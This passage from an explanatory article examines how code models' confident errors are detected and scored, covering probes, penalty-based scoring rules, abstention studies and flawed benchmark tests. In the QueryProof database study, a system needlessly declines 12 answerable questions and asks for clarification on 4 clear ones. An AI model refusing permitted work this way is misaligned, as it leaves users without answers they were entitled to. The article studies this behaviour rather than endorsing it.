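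An answer counts as misresolved only if context-stripped decoding gives one digit at least half the probability, averaged over the late layers. This definition almost guarantees low entropy, so the first term does little to distinguish misresolved answers from resolved ones. The distinction therefore depends mainly on the other two terms, which require the probe to disagree. In the last row the probe does not disagree, and the wrong answer scores as well as the right one.

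Across 16 models, ρ separated resolved answers from all others with a pooled AUC of 0.850, ranging from 0.764 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.901 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Another table in the first version of the paper gives the pooled AUC as 0.888. Neither figure exactly measures how well ρ separates right answers from wrong ones, because some answers that never reach joint correctness are still right.

The first version also has results for each outcome. For misresolved answers, Chen and colleagues kept the entropy term and reversed the other two, giving (1 − h) × d × (1 − a). This score separated misresolved answers from resolved and overprocessed ones with an AUC of 0.852, but misresolved answers are rare, at 16,535 of 372,600. When the researchers sorted every answer by outcome, they found 42% of the misresolved ones, and only 30% of the answers they labelled misresolved were labelled correctly. Some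 of the false alarms were presumably errors of another kind, so the label may be more useful as a general warning than these figures imply.

Using both readouts helps most in telling the failures apart. A classifier trained on features from both averaged 62% accuracy over the four outcomes, compared with about 40% for either readout alone and 25% for guessing. For predicting only whether a task was resolved, one readout was nearly enough, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 compared with 0.925 for both.

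Much of this success may come from the probe being better at the task than the model. At its best layer, the probe gives the right digit for about 80% of programs, while the published counts imply that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answers about 46% correctly. When the two disagree, the probe is usually right. It became this accurate by training on correct answers to the same kinds of toy program, and only that training lets the detector work without an answer key during use.

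Chen and colleagues also tried signals from context-stripped decoding alone. The best signal of an overprocessed answer was a sustained rise in entropy over the late layers, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of program. This signal can't detect a misresolved answer that stays concentrated on one digit.

Ordinary code would need a different detector. The probe chooses between ten digits and a class for everything else, which works because every test program returns a single digit. A function that returns a list or a sentence has no such fixed set of answers, and there may be many correct ways to write a new program, so it is unclear what the two readouts would have to agree on.

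## How scoring can count confident errors

Published results for code models are usually a single number, the share of tasks solved. For output prediction, this is accuracy. For code generation, it is often pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first program passes the tests. Both measures give zero points for either a wrong answer or no answer, so a model loses no points by answering when it should have declined.

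Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks and each gets 70 right. Model A gives wrong answers to the other 30. Model B gives 5 wrong answers and declines 25 tasks. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but 30% of Model A's answers are wrong, compared with 6.7% of Model B's (5 of 75).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a scoring rule that tells the two apart. The instructions for each task state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper's text says 2, but its formula gives 3), so the scores are

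Model A: 70 − 3 × 30 = −20

Model B: 70 − 3 × 5 = 55

The penalty has this form so that a model gains by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold. If that chance is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive when p is greater than t. The choice of threshold makes a large difference to the scores:

| Threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
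|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 25 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy. A model that declined every task would score 0 in every row, so it would beat Model A at thresholds of 0.75 and above. The table uses the same answers from each model at every threshold, but a model that followed the instructions would decline more often as the threshold rose.

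The rule can also reverse a ranking of real agents. In Mehta's SWE-bench runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 65% of runs and submitted a failing patch on 32%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 50% and submitted a failing patch on 20%. Per 100 runs, Claude scores 33 points and Gemini 30 at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 Claude scores −31 and Gemini −10. Neither model was told of any penalty, and Gemini sometimes submitted no patch because it got stuck, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either would judge when to decline.

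### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues begin with the example of a student taking an exam. If a blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers train models to do well on such benchmarks, so the models learn to guess.

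"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a separate benchmark for made-up answers would do little to reduce them, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. It proposes adding confidence thresholds to those benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and stating the threshold in the instructions. If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, a cautious model would win under a heavy penalty and a bold one under a light penalty, and developers could not agree on which was better.

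The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim that benchmarks affect how models behave depends on how developers work, and the paper has no experiment to support it. Some evidence comes from training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a model only for right answers often worsens its calibration and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. Having models state a confidence after reasoning, and adding a Brier score for that confidence to the reward, improved both accuracy and calibration.

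*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that higher accuracy was not associated with lower hallucination rates or better calibration among several frontier models. Accuracy scores are therefore a poor guide to which model makes the fewest confident errors.

Kalai and colleagues concede that their three outcomes are too coarse, because some errors are worse than others. This matters for code, where one failing patch may need only a one-character fix and another may delete a user's data. They also accept that the thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, since how much harm an error does depends on the application.

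### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

A more practical objection is that models may not respond to the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for declining. The questions came from three benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. The size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often models declined, and explicitly instructing them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made little difference.

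The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in the comparison, mainly because fewer answers were submitted. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.537 to −0.087, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten averages were still negative, so the models would have scored higher by declining every question.

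*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the rule of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of four small open models, using short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this share to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold. According to Moon, four larger, frontier models did somewhat better in a later test by Kalai and colleagues, declining more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that always declines.

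For code, the closest evidence comes from Rathnasuriya and Yang. They tried a 95% confidence instruction that also stated a high penalty for mistakes, but it did not reliably make models decline.

Training may work better than instructions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models trained with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. Models trained with different penalties differed in how cautious they were, but a model trained for one penalty did better than a single model meant to handle them all. Kalai and colleagues had hoped that one model could be best at every stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a training method that teaches a model to adjust to the threshold in its prompt, which an earlier method failed to do.

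Behavior learned this way can be fragile. Moon trained a small model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and at 0.75 it answered only 1% of the questions. When the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%.

The alternative is selective prediction, where software outside the model applies the threshold. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) uses tasks with known results to set a rule for which tasks a model should decline. The rule has a statistical guarantee if new tasks resemble the ones used to set it. A rule set on MBPP also worked on HumanEval without a significant loss, but this is a weak test because both benchmarks consist of short Python functions. In Moon's experiments, a threshold set on one collection of trivia questions and applied to another scored worse at 0.75 than declining every question.

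### Errors on tasks that look easy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". But a model that makes a confident error is not uncertain. If it wrongly rates a task as easy, it will answer even if it follows the scoring rule perfectly.

Suppose Model A was 0.95 confident in all 70 of its right answers and 20 of its wrong ones, and 0.40 confident in the other 10 wrong ones. If it follows the rule at a threshold of 0.75, it declines those 10 tasks, and its score rises from −20 to 10 (70 − 3 × 20). At a threshold of 0.9, the 20 remaining errors subtract 180 points and bring the score down to −110, but the model still answers those tasks under the rule because its confidence is above the threshold.

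A penalty thus makes confident errors show up in the score, but it doesn't help the model find them. Training with a penalty could lower the model's confidence on all 90 of these tasks, as recalibration does. Under a strict threshold, the model would then decline to give the 70 right answers too.

### Refusals and wrong answers in a database test

Few studies of code count wrong answers and refusals separately. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) does so for systems that answer business questions by writing queries for the databases of two invented companies. Of the 80 questions in the final test, 40 had an answer in the database. For the other 40, the right response was to decline, refuse a forbidden action, or ask what the user meant. Checking that a query runs is not enough, because a query for a question with no answer can still run normally and return a plausible number.

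Lee's system, QueryProof, combines a model of 7 billion parameters with fixed rules. The rules use a list of business definitions and the structure of the database to decide whether to answer, and they check each result. Lee compared it with a model of 32 billion parameters that had no such rules. The published rates imply these counts:

| Response | QueryProof | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 24 | 16 |
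| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 0 | 20 |
| No answer to an answerable question | 16 | 4 |
| Answer where none was due | 13 | 29 |
| Right refusal or request for clarification | 19 | 8 |
| Other wrong response | 8 | 3 |

QueryProof responded correctly to 43 questions and the larger model to 24. Lee reports no silent wrong answers (wrong numbers given for answerable questions) for QueryProof and four for the larger model. That count must leave out some errors, since the larger model's published accuracy implies 20 errors. Lee may have put the others in a different category, such as errors caused by a change in the database.

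QueryProof avoided wrong answers, but only by being needlessly cautious. It declined 12 answerable questions and asked for clarification on four that were already clear, so it failed to answer 40% of the answerable questions. A confidence threshold caused some of these failures. Without the threshold and a larger model to take over doubtful cases, QueryProof gave 26 right answers and two wrong ones to answerable questions. With both, it gave 24 right answers and no wrong ones.

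The threshold did not reduce the number of answers to questions that should not have received one, which was 13 with or without it. QueryProof's confidence score depended mainly on how long and complicated the query was, and Lee had fitted it only on answerable questions. A short query therefore received a high confidence score even when the question had no answer, and a threshold cannot catch confident errors of this kind.

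The study also shows a gap in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which gives no points for declining to answer, even when declining is correct. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, with the 13 unwarranted answers counted as wrong, QueryProof scores −15 if correct refusals earn nothing and 4 if they earn one point each.

The comparison between the two systems is weaker than it looks from the counts. The larger model did not have the business definitions or the checks, so its size was not the only difference. Lee also found that five phrases in QueryProof's rules must have come from the test questions, and that they matched all 16 ambiguous questions. Lee removed the phrases before the final run but acknowledges that seeing those questions may have influenced the design. The 80 questions came from only ten templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the difference in correct responses was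 no longer clearly above zero.

### Tests that accept wrong code or reject right code

An error count depends on the tests used. The original tests for HumanEval and MBPP let some faulty programs pass. EvalPlus, a project that began in 2023, added many more test inputs to produce HumanEval+ and MBPP+. If a program passed the original tests but failed the new ones, the old score had counted an error as a success.

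Larger repair tasks have the same weakness. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) searched for wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents. Judges from two model families reviewed the patches without seeing the tests or the official fix, and had to support any verdict of "incorrect" with a script that showed the fault. The judges agreed that another 172 patches were incorrect, but no script confirmed it, so the study classed them as undetermined.

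The researchers then tried to write new tests that would reject the wrong patches and still accept the good ones. They failed on 81 tasks, most often because every passing patch except the official fix was wrong, so they had no other good patch to check a new test against. An agent could pass the tests on every run of such a task without ever fixing the bug. This is even harder to notice than a silent semantic failure, where the tests reject the patch.

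Tests can also reject good code. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks, selected from the benchmark's 500 because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details of the official fix that a correct patch did not need. For example, the tests for one task from the Python tool Pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description. One task for the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

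OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the benchmark's solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter, remembered from a later version of the software.

The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82 tasks if it faced the same tests. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the missing requirements, or the flaws may have been less of an obstacle than the engineers thought. Results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence, whether a pass is counted as skill or a failure as a confident error.

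Grading mistakes matter more when wrong answers are penalized. Marking a right answer as wrong lowers an ordinary score by one point, but under the rule of Kalai and colleagues it lowers the score by 1/(1 − t), which is 4 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 10 at 0.9. If faulty tests caused all five of Model B's apparent errors, it made no errors and its score at 0.75 should be 75 instead of 55. If weak tests passed 10 wrong answers from Model A, its score should be −60 instead of −20. The fewer errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that may be due to faulty tests, so evaluators should examine the failures before calling them confident errors.

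### What an evaluation should report

Accuracy or pass@1 can stay in the results, but readers need other figures beside it to see how many errors are confident:

- The numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, with needless refusals separate from justified ones. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their own costs. The evaluation also has to say what counts as declining. For one model, Moon's two ways of recognising refusals classed 20% and 1% of replies as refusals. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gives agents tasks where the bug is already fixed and counts only undesirable edits as a failure to decline, which is more lenient than Mehta's rule that any edit is a mistake.
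- The number of wrong answers above a stated confidence level, along with the measure of confidence and the total number of answers above that level. For the version of Model A described above, this would be 20 wrong out of 90 answers with a confidence above 0.9. An average calibration error would not tell a user how many errors a filter at 0.9 lets through. If the instructions state a threshold, results at several thresholds are needed to show whether the model takes any notice of it.
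- Results from repeated runs, with the number of runs, the temperature, and the number of tasks on which every run failed. These figures separate random errors from recurring ones. Agents that submit a patch every time and agents that sometimes give up should have separate counts, because only the second kind gives the user a warning.
- The shares of resolved, overprocessed, misresolved and unresolved answers, for models whose hidden states are available, together with the cut-off that separates the last two. A cut-off above the one half that Chen and colleagues used would turn some misresolved answers into unresolved ones without any change in the model.
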